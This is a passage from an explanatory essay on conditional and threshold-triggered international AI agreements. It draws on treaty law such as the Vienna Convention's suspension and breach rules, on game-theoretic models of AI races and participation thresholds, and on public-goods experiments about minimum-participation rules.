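# Conditional and Threshold-Triggered International Agreements on AI, and Whether Suspension Clauses Keep Them Credible

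## What does it mean for an AI agreement to be conditional?

In a conditional international agreement, a state's obligations depend on what other states do or on some finding about the world. Some agreements bind nobody until enough states, or particular states, have joined. Others let the parties suspend compliance while an important state stays outside or breaks the rules. Environmental and disarmament treaties have long specified who must join before anyone is bound. Researchers drafting proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023 also have to decide what conditions to set.

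Suppose a government is willing to cap the size of the AI models its companies may train, but only if its main rival accepts the same cap. A shared cap would lower the risk for both. But if the government acted alone, it would lose its lead or fall further behind, and most of the danger would remain because the rival would still be building. So the government wants its promise to start and stop when the rival's does.

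The United States and China were far from such a bargain in September 2026, though people on each side were already making restraint depend on the other. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to adopt one. An account with links to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that its safety rules work on its own companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and had just called for a slower pace, conceded that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, add that Beijing will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

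The companies are in much the same position as the governments. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, and one that delays a release or spends heavily on safety may give its competitors an advantage. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026) describes this as a collective action problem at two levels, with companies unable to slow down because of other companies and countries because of other countries. Each party is tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from the others' restraint without sharing the burden. In AI, a free-rider gains both the safety that comes from others slowing down and a lead over them.

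A state facing that temptation has trouble making a credible commitment, which is a promise others expect it to keep because keeping it will be in its interest when the time comes. Few would believe a government that promised to respect a cap even if its rival exceeded it. A promise that lets the government suspend the cap in that case is less demanding and may be easier to believe. But a government that regrets signing could also use the exit, and the other parties know it. The central question about these agreements is whether a right to suspend makes a promise more believable or gives states a reason to defect.

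### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers on AI agreements use "threshold" and "condition" for three separate things, and a single treaty could contain them all.

A participation threshold is the number, share or list of states that must ratify a treaty before it enters into force and binds those that have ratified. Most treaties require only a certain number of ratifications, such as the sixty needed for the statute of the International Criminal Court. A weighted threshold counts a share of something else, such as emissions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A named-party threshold requires every state on a list to ratify, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does with 44 states. According to the United Nations handbook on the final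 clauses of treaties, the stricter thresholds are meant to bring in from the outset the states without which the treaty would not work, but they normally delay entry into force.

A compute threshold applies to a model based on how much arithmetic was used to train it. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a huge body of data. Each step of arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk when their training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds, ranging ten-thousandfold from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

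Regulators like to count computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because the chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so they are comparatively easy to detect and count. But computation is only loosely linked to danger. The link rests on observed regularities, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, so some researchers want the threshold revised every couple of months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap on training computation.

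The third meaning concerns danger. A trigger is an event or finding that activates or suspends an obligation, and a risk trigger is a finding that an AI system has become too dangerous to continue with without restrictions. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, models above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks proved unacceptable. Amodei's proposal is similar. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express, 2026) that an evaluator inside the laboratory would watch for specified dangerous capabilities, and checkpoints would activate when a model showed them. Finke looks at conditions that loosen or end restrictions instead of imposing them. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the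 cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently.

These triggers vary widely in how open they are to dispute. An official can check a participation threshold by counting documents, or by adding up shares if the treaty defines them properly. Estimating the FLOP in a training run is harder, but it still produces a number. A risk trigger requires judgement, and the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty that suspends its obligations on a finding of danger or safety will therefore depend on uncertain judgements.

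### From signature to entry into force

In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Such an understanding may carry political weight, but under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) it is a treaty only if it is a written agreement between states under international law. The convention also sets rules for how treaties begin, pause and end, many of which apply only when the treaty itself does not provide otherwise.

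The United Nations treaty database lists 119 parties to the Convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Much of its content still binds the United States as customary law, the rules that bind states because states have long treated them as binding. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that the Convention's articles on breach and changed circumstances reflect custom in many respects.

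Signing a multilateral treaty usually does not bind a state to the treaty's main obligations. Ratification does, and the interval between the two gives a government time to win domestic approval and pass any laws it needs. An AI treaty would need such laws because the Convention covers agreements between states, so a cap would bind a frontier developer only through the law of its own country.

States have some duties during the interval. Under Article 18, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for entry into force, provided that the wait is not "unduly delayed", for which the Convention sets no specific time limit. One can fairly argue that a rush of giant training runs between signature and entry into force would defeat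 the purpose of a training cap, since nobody can untrain a model. But Article 18 does not bring the cap into effect early, and even this limited duty might lapse if the treaty waited years for one reluctant power.

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention lets each treaty set its own conditions for entry into force. If a treaty sets none, every state that negotiated it must consent. This rule is so demanding that, according to the United Nations handbook, it has never operated for any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. Even an ordinary threshold can take a long time to meet. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications and entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after negotiators finished it in May 1969.

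Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it. For example, the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines let each ratifying state declare that it would observe the core ban immediately. Two rival states could use this route to start an AI cap within weeks. But by default, a state can end provisional application just by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, so there is little assurance that the restraint will last.

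Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires each party to perform it in good faith. A treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so a rival that never joined an AI cap does not breach it by training models above the cap.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty already in force does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. The Genocide Convention does say otherwise, and lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than sixteen parties. Without such a clause, an AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China to take effect would most likely still bind the remaining parties after one of the two left.

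### Leaving, pausing and answering a breach

Withdrawal ends one state's obligations while the treaty continues for the rest. Article 54 permits it on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that states cannot withdraw, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The Secretary-General concluded that it could do so only if every other party agreed.

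Where Article 56 does allow a state to leave, the state must give at least twelve months' notice, which is a long time in AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and suggests a notice period of four months, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

Suspension is milder because the treaty survives, though some or all of its obligations stop for a time. Article 57 allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. Article 58 lets a smaller group of parties suspend provisions among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the suspension does not affect the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Two leading AI powers that agreed to lift a training cap only for each other would struggle to meet these conditions, because the models they trained could endanger everyone. According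 to the United Nations handbook, treaties that provide for their own suspension as a whole are uncommon, and clauses suspending particular provisions are more common, especially in economic treaties.

Under Article 44, a right to suspend that the treaty grants covers the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise, so drafters of an AI agreement who want to lift the cap while inspections continue have to write that into the suspension clause. Under Article 72, states must not obstruct the treaty's resumption during a suspension. It is unclear what this would require of an AI developer. A country can take a missile out of service when a treaty resumes, but a model trained during a six-month suspension still exists at the end of it, possibly in many copies.

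States have a right to respond to another party's breach even if the treaty has no suspension clause. Article 60 applies to a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may invoke the breach as a ground for suspending or ending the agreement. In a treaty with more parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or terminate it, either towards the violator or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position.

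This last right exists because of arms control. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Convention, explained that if one party violated a disarmament treaty, another could not rearm to protect itself without also breaching its obligations to the parties that had complied. A cap on AI training raises the same problem, because a state that exceeds it does so towards every party at once. An AI treaty among several states would therefore probably carry a right to suspend after a serious breach even if its text did not mention one.

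The right is slow to exercise and narrow in scope. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. This process starts only after the detection lag, the time it takes to discover the breach. Preparing for a breach also does not count as one. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia was entitled to do construction work that did not settle the outcome in advance, and acted wrongfully only when it put its diversion of the river into operation. By the same reasoning, a party that hoards chips and builds vast data centres does not violate a limit on training until a run exceeds it, unless the treaty also limits chips and data centres.

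The International Law Commission was deliberately cautious. It recorded that some jurists wanted a broad right to abandon a treaty after a breach, because without effective international enforcement the innocent party had few other sanctions. Others feared that a state would use a trivial or invented breach as an excuse to leave a treaty it now found embarrassing. The Commission compromised by requiring that the breach be serious and that states follow a procedure. Both worries apply in much the same way to suspension clauses in AI agreements.

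Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is even narrower. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced. The International Law Commission kept the rule narrow because international circumstances are always changing and a state can easily claim that a treaty no longer fits them. In the Danube case, Hungary cited the end of socialist economic integration and new knowledge about environmental damage, among other things, but it lost and the treaty remained in force.

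Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a non-member state gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. I doubt it would help the members much.

The obstacle is the word "foresee", because any negotiator of a training cap would worry first about an outsider catching up, and a government could hardly call that unforeseen later. Article 60 would not help either, because a state that never joined has not breached the treaty. The default rules therefore give a government some protection if a rival joins and cheats, but very little if the rival stays out. A government that wants its own restraint to depend on the rival's membership has to negotiate that condition into the text, as a participation threshold at the start, a suspension clause for later, or both.

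## Why would a state promise restraint only if enough others join?

Economists began to study participation thresholds in the early 1990s, when climate change had become a treaty issue. Cutting emissions invites free-riding because one country pays and the whole world benefits. AI restraint also invites free-riding, to the extent that it lowers the risk of a disaster that would affect every country.

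Suppose ten equal states can each either restrain themselves or carry on. A state loses 4.5 units of benefit by restraining itself, but each state that does so gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. Restraint therefore leaves a state 3.5 units worse off than carrying on, whatever the others do. If six others already restrain themselves, for instance, a state gets 6 by carrying on and 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 by joining them. So no state restrains itself and all of them get zero, although each would get 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 if all ten did.

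### How large a group holds together without a threshold

Suppose some of the states form a group and decide jointly. The group will restrain itself only if its members gain from doing so, which requires at least five states.

| States restraining themselves | Each of them earns | Each other state earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
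| 10 | 5.5 | – |

A group of five is stable. If one member left, the other four would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. No outsider would join, because an outsider earns 5 and would earn only 1.5 as the sixth member. A group of six is unstable because any member could leave and earn 5 instead of 1.5 while the other five continue.

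Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. No court or world government makes the members comply, so the agreement lasts only while each member would lose by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of this. In one, the membership, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders are all settled together, and in the other the same countries deal with each other indefinitely. Both models imply that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The same is true in the example, where five states out of ten produce half of the total gain from full restraint (27.5 out of 55). With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the stable group would still have five members, and they would produce a twentieth of the gain from restraint by all hundred.

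Reducing what a state gives up through restraint does not solve the problem. If that loss fell from 4.5 to 2.5, three states would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable group would shrink to three. Each member would still have a net gain of 0.5, but the total gain across all ten states would fall from 27.5 to 22.5.

### A threshold of ten, and the holdout

Suppose the ten states write a treaty that enters into force only when all of them have ratified it, and assume for now that no state restrains itself unless the treaty is in force. A state that refuses gets zero, and a state that ratifies along with the rest gets 5.5. The threshold makes every state pivotal, meaning that its decision determines whether the agreement operates. The members of the five-state group were pivotal too, but only because restraint is not worthwhile for a group of four, and they had far less to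 lose.

The weak point is the assumption that the treaty really would fail if one state refused. The other nine can still earn 4.5 each by going ahead without it, but zero if they stick to their own rule, so they are tempted to lower the threshold to nine. A state that expects them to do this can hold out and earn 9, compared with the 5.5 it would earn as a member.

Just as nine states would go ahead without one, eight would go ahead without two, since they would still earn 3.5 each, and so on down to five. The threat to abandon the treaty is believable only at five, because four states would lose by continuing. If the parties can freely renegotiate a failed threshold, they end up where they would have been without a threshold. Barrett's second model accounts for this by requiring agreements to be "renegotiation-proof", so that a threatened punishment counts only if the parties would not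 prefer to call it off when the time came.

In practice renegotiation takes effort and can fail, so a threshold puts some pressure on a holdout. A state that holds out gets 9 if the others go ahead without it and zero if they do not, compared with a sure 5.5 if it joins. On average, it does better by holding out only if it thinks the chance that the others will go ahead is above 61 per cent. That chance might be lower if amending the treaty would need a new conference and fresh votes in nine legislatures. Provisional application makes the others more likely to go ahead, so drafters who want that pressure have a reason to omit it.

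The example also treats every state's restraint as equally valuable, which is doubtful for AI. If the absent state is one of the two leading developers, the other nine may gain almost nothing by restraining themselves, and then they have no reason to lower the threshold. The threat to let the treaty fail is more believable for a key participant, a state whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose, than for the average party to a climate treaty. (The same question returns after a treaty has begun, when the remaining parties have to decide whether to suspend it because one has left.)

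### Who chooses the threshold?

States that expect to free-ride still have to agree to the minimum participation clause. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) asked why they would accept this constraint. In their model, countries first set the threshold, then decide whether to join, and finally choose their policies. The countries can agree on a threshold even though some of them will not sign.

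In the ten-state example, the one outsider earns 9 with a threshold of nine, whereas an outsider to the five-member group earns only 5. A state that plans to stay out therefore wants a high threshold for everyone else. Members also do better, earning 4.5 each instead of 0.5. The only losers are the states that would have stayed out of the group of five but join the group of nine. They earn 4.5 instead of 5.

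Each state would prefer to stay out while the others restrain themselves, and bargaining power may decide which one does. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) studied unequal states that choose their own threshold. Requiring every state to join would be efficient, but they found equilibria in which the rule lets at least one state free-ride. This can happen when a state is able to exploit its bargaining position. Suppose one of the ten states drafts the treaty and the others can only accept the text or go without a treaty. The drafter can set the threshold at nine and announce that it will not join. The others accept because a payoff of 4.5 each is better than nothing, and the drafter gets 9.

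Unequal costs give a reluctant state more bargaining power. If restraint costs one state 8 instead of 4.5, full participation is worth only 2 to it, and it will hold out if it sees more than a 22 per cent chance that the others will proceed without it. Its restraint is still worth a total of 9 to the other nine states, so they could pay it 7, the amount it gives up by joining, and still come out ahead. But such payments reward the threat to stay out, which gives other states a reason to exaggerate their own costs.

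Drafters also have to allow for states that want to ratify but fail to. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, de Meza, Black and Levi (1993) looked for the best ratification level for a treaty on the greenhouse effect, varying the number of countries and how benefits were spread among them. They found that the best level changed little with circumstances, and that a large number of countries could improve a treaty's prospects.

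A threshold of ten looks less attractive once failure is possible. If each of the ten states has an independent one-in-twenty chance of failing to ratify, because of a hostile legislature or a change of government, all ten ratify only 60 per cent of the time, and the average state can expect 3.3. With a threshold of nine, the treaty enters into force 91 per cent of the time, and the average state can expect 4.5 even if exactly nine then take part. A threshold of eight is safer still but brings slightly less, about 4.3, because the group is smaller. On these numbers it is worth leaving room for one failure, although a deliberate free-rider would take advantage of that room.

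Harstad's *Flexible Integration* studied cooperation in the European Union and found that the best participation scheme that treats members alike combines a minimum participation rule with a mandatory one. It also found that letting members opt out works better when they differ a lot and affect each other little. AI rivals differ a lot, but they also affect each other a lot, and no one can impose mandatory participation on the United States or China.

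### Waiting for the others

With a threshold of ten, universal ratification is an equilibrium in the game-theory sense, meaning that no state gains by changing its own choice alone. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because one state's ratification changes nothing if no other state is going to ratify.

In the example, this bad outcome is fragile because a government loses nothing by ratifying early. The treaty does not require restraint until it enters into force, and the early ratification might be the last one needed. But real ratification takes legislative time and political capital. Suppose ratifying lowers a government's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the treaty ever operates. The government should then ratify only if it sees at least a 9 per cent chance that the other nine all will. If it thinks each of them is 90 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the rest, the chance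 that all nine will is 39 per cent, and it ratifies. If it thinks each is 75 per cent likely, the chance drops below 8 per cent, and it waits. Other governments with the same estimate also wait, so the treaty fails even though all of them wanted it to succeed.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, treats minimum-participation clauses as an answer to this sort of doubt. It compares them to provision points, under which pledges take effect only if enough people make them, as with a crowdfunding target. A threshold protects a state from being left to restrain itself alone, but it does not assure the state that others will join. Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to such rules as the theory predicts.

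### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem

Before any treaty, the ten states are in a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that, by definition, each player in such a dilemma does best by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Barrett (1999) placed tuna overfishing, ozone depletion and climate change among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their primitive form.

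In an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The obstacle to cooperation is fear that the other side will defect, rather than temptation to defect while it cooperates.

A threshold of ten turns the ten-state prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem at the ratification stage, since each state now wants to ratify if the rest do. But it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat once the treaty is in force. A member that secretly stops restraining itself still saves 4.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 3.5. States in a true assurance problem have no such incentive. They would mostly need a way to start together and some confidence that the others were restraining themselves too. A threshold could therefore provide most of what an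 AI agreement needs if the leading states face an assurance problem, but much less if they face a prisoner's dilemma. Which of the two they face depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is.

### What the models of AI races imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest formal model and reaches a pessimistic result. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival is worth 1 minus the level of enmity between teams, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

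When skill and skimping on safety matter about equally and no team knows how capable anyone is, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams at full enmity and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. The result depends heavily on how the teams feel about each other. It also depends on the assumption that a disaster can never be worse than defeat by a hated rival, which leaves out a government that would rather lose the race than see anyone lose control of the technology.

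Later models allow for this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to replace human thinking in most tasks. Each country can proceed at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from a more dangerous system. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, where *x* is below one half.

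Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the gain is 2. Two governments that put *c*, the harm from a dangerous system, at 1 will both accelerate. If they put it at 3, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to.

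Abraham and his colleagues' second version spreads the race over many rounds, with ordinary profits from AI along the way. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided caution is also more profitable in the meantime. This suggests governments would do better to agree early, because the incentive to race grows as AGI gets closer.

Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is already an assurance problem for anyone who understands the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar case with numbers in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Two countries that both refrain get 5 each, while a country that races alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, the payoff is somewhere between 0 and 3. With these payoffs, a country that is more than 60 per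 cent confident of its rival's restraint should refrain too, wherever in that range the payoff from a mutual race falls. But this conclusion depends on the choice of 5 and 3, because a country that believes winning alone is worth 6 faces a prisoner's dilemma again.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies how bad losing control of AI would be and works out when states change their behaviour. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two turning points. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above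 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so they need no treaty. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the first turning point falls to about 0.8.

In the RAND model, a country has no reason to pause once its rival has accelerated, however great the danger, because one accelerating country already exposes both to the full harm. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can have reason to pause even then, because the danger depends on how careful the winner is and a state that pauses keeps some chance of winning safely. The disagreement matters for treaty design because a state that would pause anyway cannot credibly make its pause conditional on anyone else's.

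This happens in one of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. A state with a large lead is frightened enough to want a pause and secure enough to take one, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and races. If an agreement took effect only when both ratified, the leader's implied threat not to pause alone would be empty, much like the nine states' threat to abandon their treaty, because the leader prefers to pause even after the other state refuses.

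At the other extreme, two states may not want mutual restraint at all. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both play safe earn 1. Game theorists call this "deadlock". In any single round, the players would gain nothing from an agreement to play safe. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

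So the same race can be a deadlock for a government that thinks the danger is small, a prisoner's dilemma for one that takes the danger seriously but values the lead more, and an assurance problem for one that fears a catastrophe above all. Roussel and colleagues believe that opinion is moving towards the last of these, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. That evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that the American or Chinese government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and the two governments could well hold different views. Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risk and a way for each side to check on the other.

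### Whether the rivals can see each other

The models differ on whether information increases risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk of disaster in the case above rises from 50 to 67 per cent when two equally hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a close competitor cuts safety to stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

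In one model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on this risk and three rates: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing and a joint slowdown are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a joint slowdown still is.

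If α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent and safety research moves at half speed, the two cutoffs for a constant risk are 10 and 20 per cent a year. Firms, which count only their own lost profits, would therefore race despite a 9 per cent annual risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society, as governments presumably would.

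When risk is in the middle range, each firm holds back because it knows that the other would respond to a breach by racing. This deterrent works only if the other finds out in time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can develop AI systems internally before deploying them, and a firm that races in secret during this lag builds a lead that its rival cannot erase. If the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only when the lag is short enough, but if the risk is high enough from the start, pacing can survive any lag.

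The two models conflict because they describe different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards, so they learn only how close the competition is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch what a rival does and respond. Parties to an AI agreement would need this second kind of knowledge before deployment, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research.

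## Do people cooperate more when an agreement needs a minimum number of members?

Economists have tested these predictions by paying students to play small versions of the ten-state problem. In a common version, four players each receive 20 points and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player, so for each point given, the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If nobody gives, each player keeps 20. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32. If three players give everything and one gives nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free-rider with 44.

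### Refusing to carry a free-rider

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players commit before they contributed. Students in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, they first said whether they were willing to commit to giving all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and any of them could veto the agreement. If nobody did, the members put all their points into the pot and shared a running cost of 2 points. Non-members could still give nothing. Other groups played the same game with no way to commit.

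Players who could commit gave an average of 10.6 points a round, compared with 5.0 for those who could not. Without commitment, giving fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last. The benefit was less clear when each point in the pot returned 0.65 instead of 0.4. Giving in that version was already high without commitment, averaging 12.4 points, and the average of 14.1 with commitment was close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

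At the lower rate, a player who cares only about points should accept any agreement with at least three members, and the strictest form of the theory predicts three members and one free-rider. But the students mostly wanted either all four players to join or no agreement at all. Of the agreements that took effect, 83 per cent included all four players. Groups went ahead 69 per cent of the time when all four players volunteered and 23 per cent of the time when only three did. Going ahead with three members would have gained each member about 3 points and the outsider 24.

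This reluctance makes a participation threshold more believable than the theory suggests. In the ten-state example, nine states could not credibly threaten to abandon a treaty over one holdout, because they would earn more by going ahead. Three students in much the same position usually did abandon the agreement, and a would-be free-rider who expects this has a good reason to join. But it also means that some agreements fail even though every member would have gained. The Amsterdam groups had an agreement in only 43 per cent of rounds.

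### Fixing the number in advance

The Amsterdam volunteers decided whether three members were enough after they saw that someone had stayed out, but a treaty normally sets the number first. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested preset minimums with 196 students in Hamburg, who played the four-player game for ten rounds in fixed groups. An agreement took effect automatically once enough players had joined, and it committed them to giving everything. Some groups needed all four players and others needed at least three. The rest needed four at first, but could try again with a minimum of three if that failed.

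| Minimum number of members | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds with all four as members | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

Lowering the minimum from four players to three did not produce more agreements. The target was easier to reach, but each player was less likely to join. The differences in how often agreements formed could be due to chance, but contributions also fell, and that drop was too large to be chance. Even free-riders, who stayed out when the minimum was three, averaged 27.1 points, slightly less than the 28.2 that players averaged when all four had to join.

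Every group in the Hamburg experiment had a threshold, so the experiment compares thresholds with each other and does not show how much having one adds to cooperation. The Amsterdam groups that could not commit are a rough benchmark because they had the same payoffs. They averaged 5.0 points, though over twice as many rounds. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm studied coalitions that could be any size. Few players joined when members had to do whatever was best for the coalition as a whole.

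The groups with a second attempt offer the closest test of renegotiation. Suppose the other three players are willing to join. The fourth gets 32 by joining, 44 by holding out if the three then go ahead, and about 20 by holding out if they do not. Holding out is therefore the better choice only if the chance that they go ahead is above 50 per cent. Second attempts succeeded only about 30 per cent of the time, less often than attempts in the groups that had a minimum of three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that some players may have been less willing to join because they took the first failure as a sign that someone meant to free-ride.

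So a fallback that everyone knows about need not stop a threshold from working. I would not rely too heavily on that figure for treaties, because the students could not talk to each other. Diplomats whose first attempt fails can spend months persuading the remaining states to go ahead and offer them something in return.

### Letting players choose the number

In McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, groups of six voted on the minimum number of members, and the number with the most votes won. Each player started with 10 points and could spend them on a single contribution that gave everyone 4.5 points. If nobody contributed, each player kept 10, and if all six did, each got 27. After the vote, players decided one at a time whether to join, and could see whether their own decision would determine if the agreement took effect.

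The groups adopted a minimum of six in 72 per cent of votes, and when they did, all six players joined 95 per cent of the time. Over the whole experiment they earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. This success rate is much higher than in Hamburg, perhaps because nobody had to guess what the others would do.

In other sessions, contributions beyond the third added no benefit. The best outcome was for three players to contribute and end with 13.5 points each while the other three ended with 23.5. Groups chose a minimum of three in about half the votes, but more than half of those agreements failed. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that minimum. In another quarter of votes, groups required all six players to contribute, and all six joined in 22 of 31 cases. Everyone ended those rounds with 13.5, so three players had each given up 10 points with no effect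 except to make the payoffs equal. In the other nine cases, the agreement failed and everyone kept 10.

This is a warning for AI agreements, where restraint by a few leading states might provide most of the safety. A treaty binding only those states could be efficient, but its members may resent protecting others who do nothing in return. They would have less reason to resent states with no prospect of building frontier models than players had to resent outsiders in the game, who could have contributed as easily as members. McEvoy and colleagues also ran sessions in which half the players got 5 points from each contribution and the other half got 4. This inequality had no significant effect, but it was tiny compared with the gap between the United States and most other countries.

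### "I will if you will"

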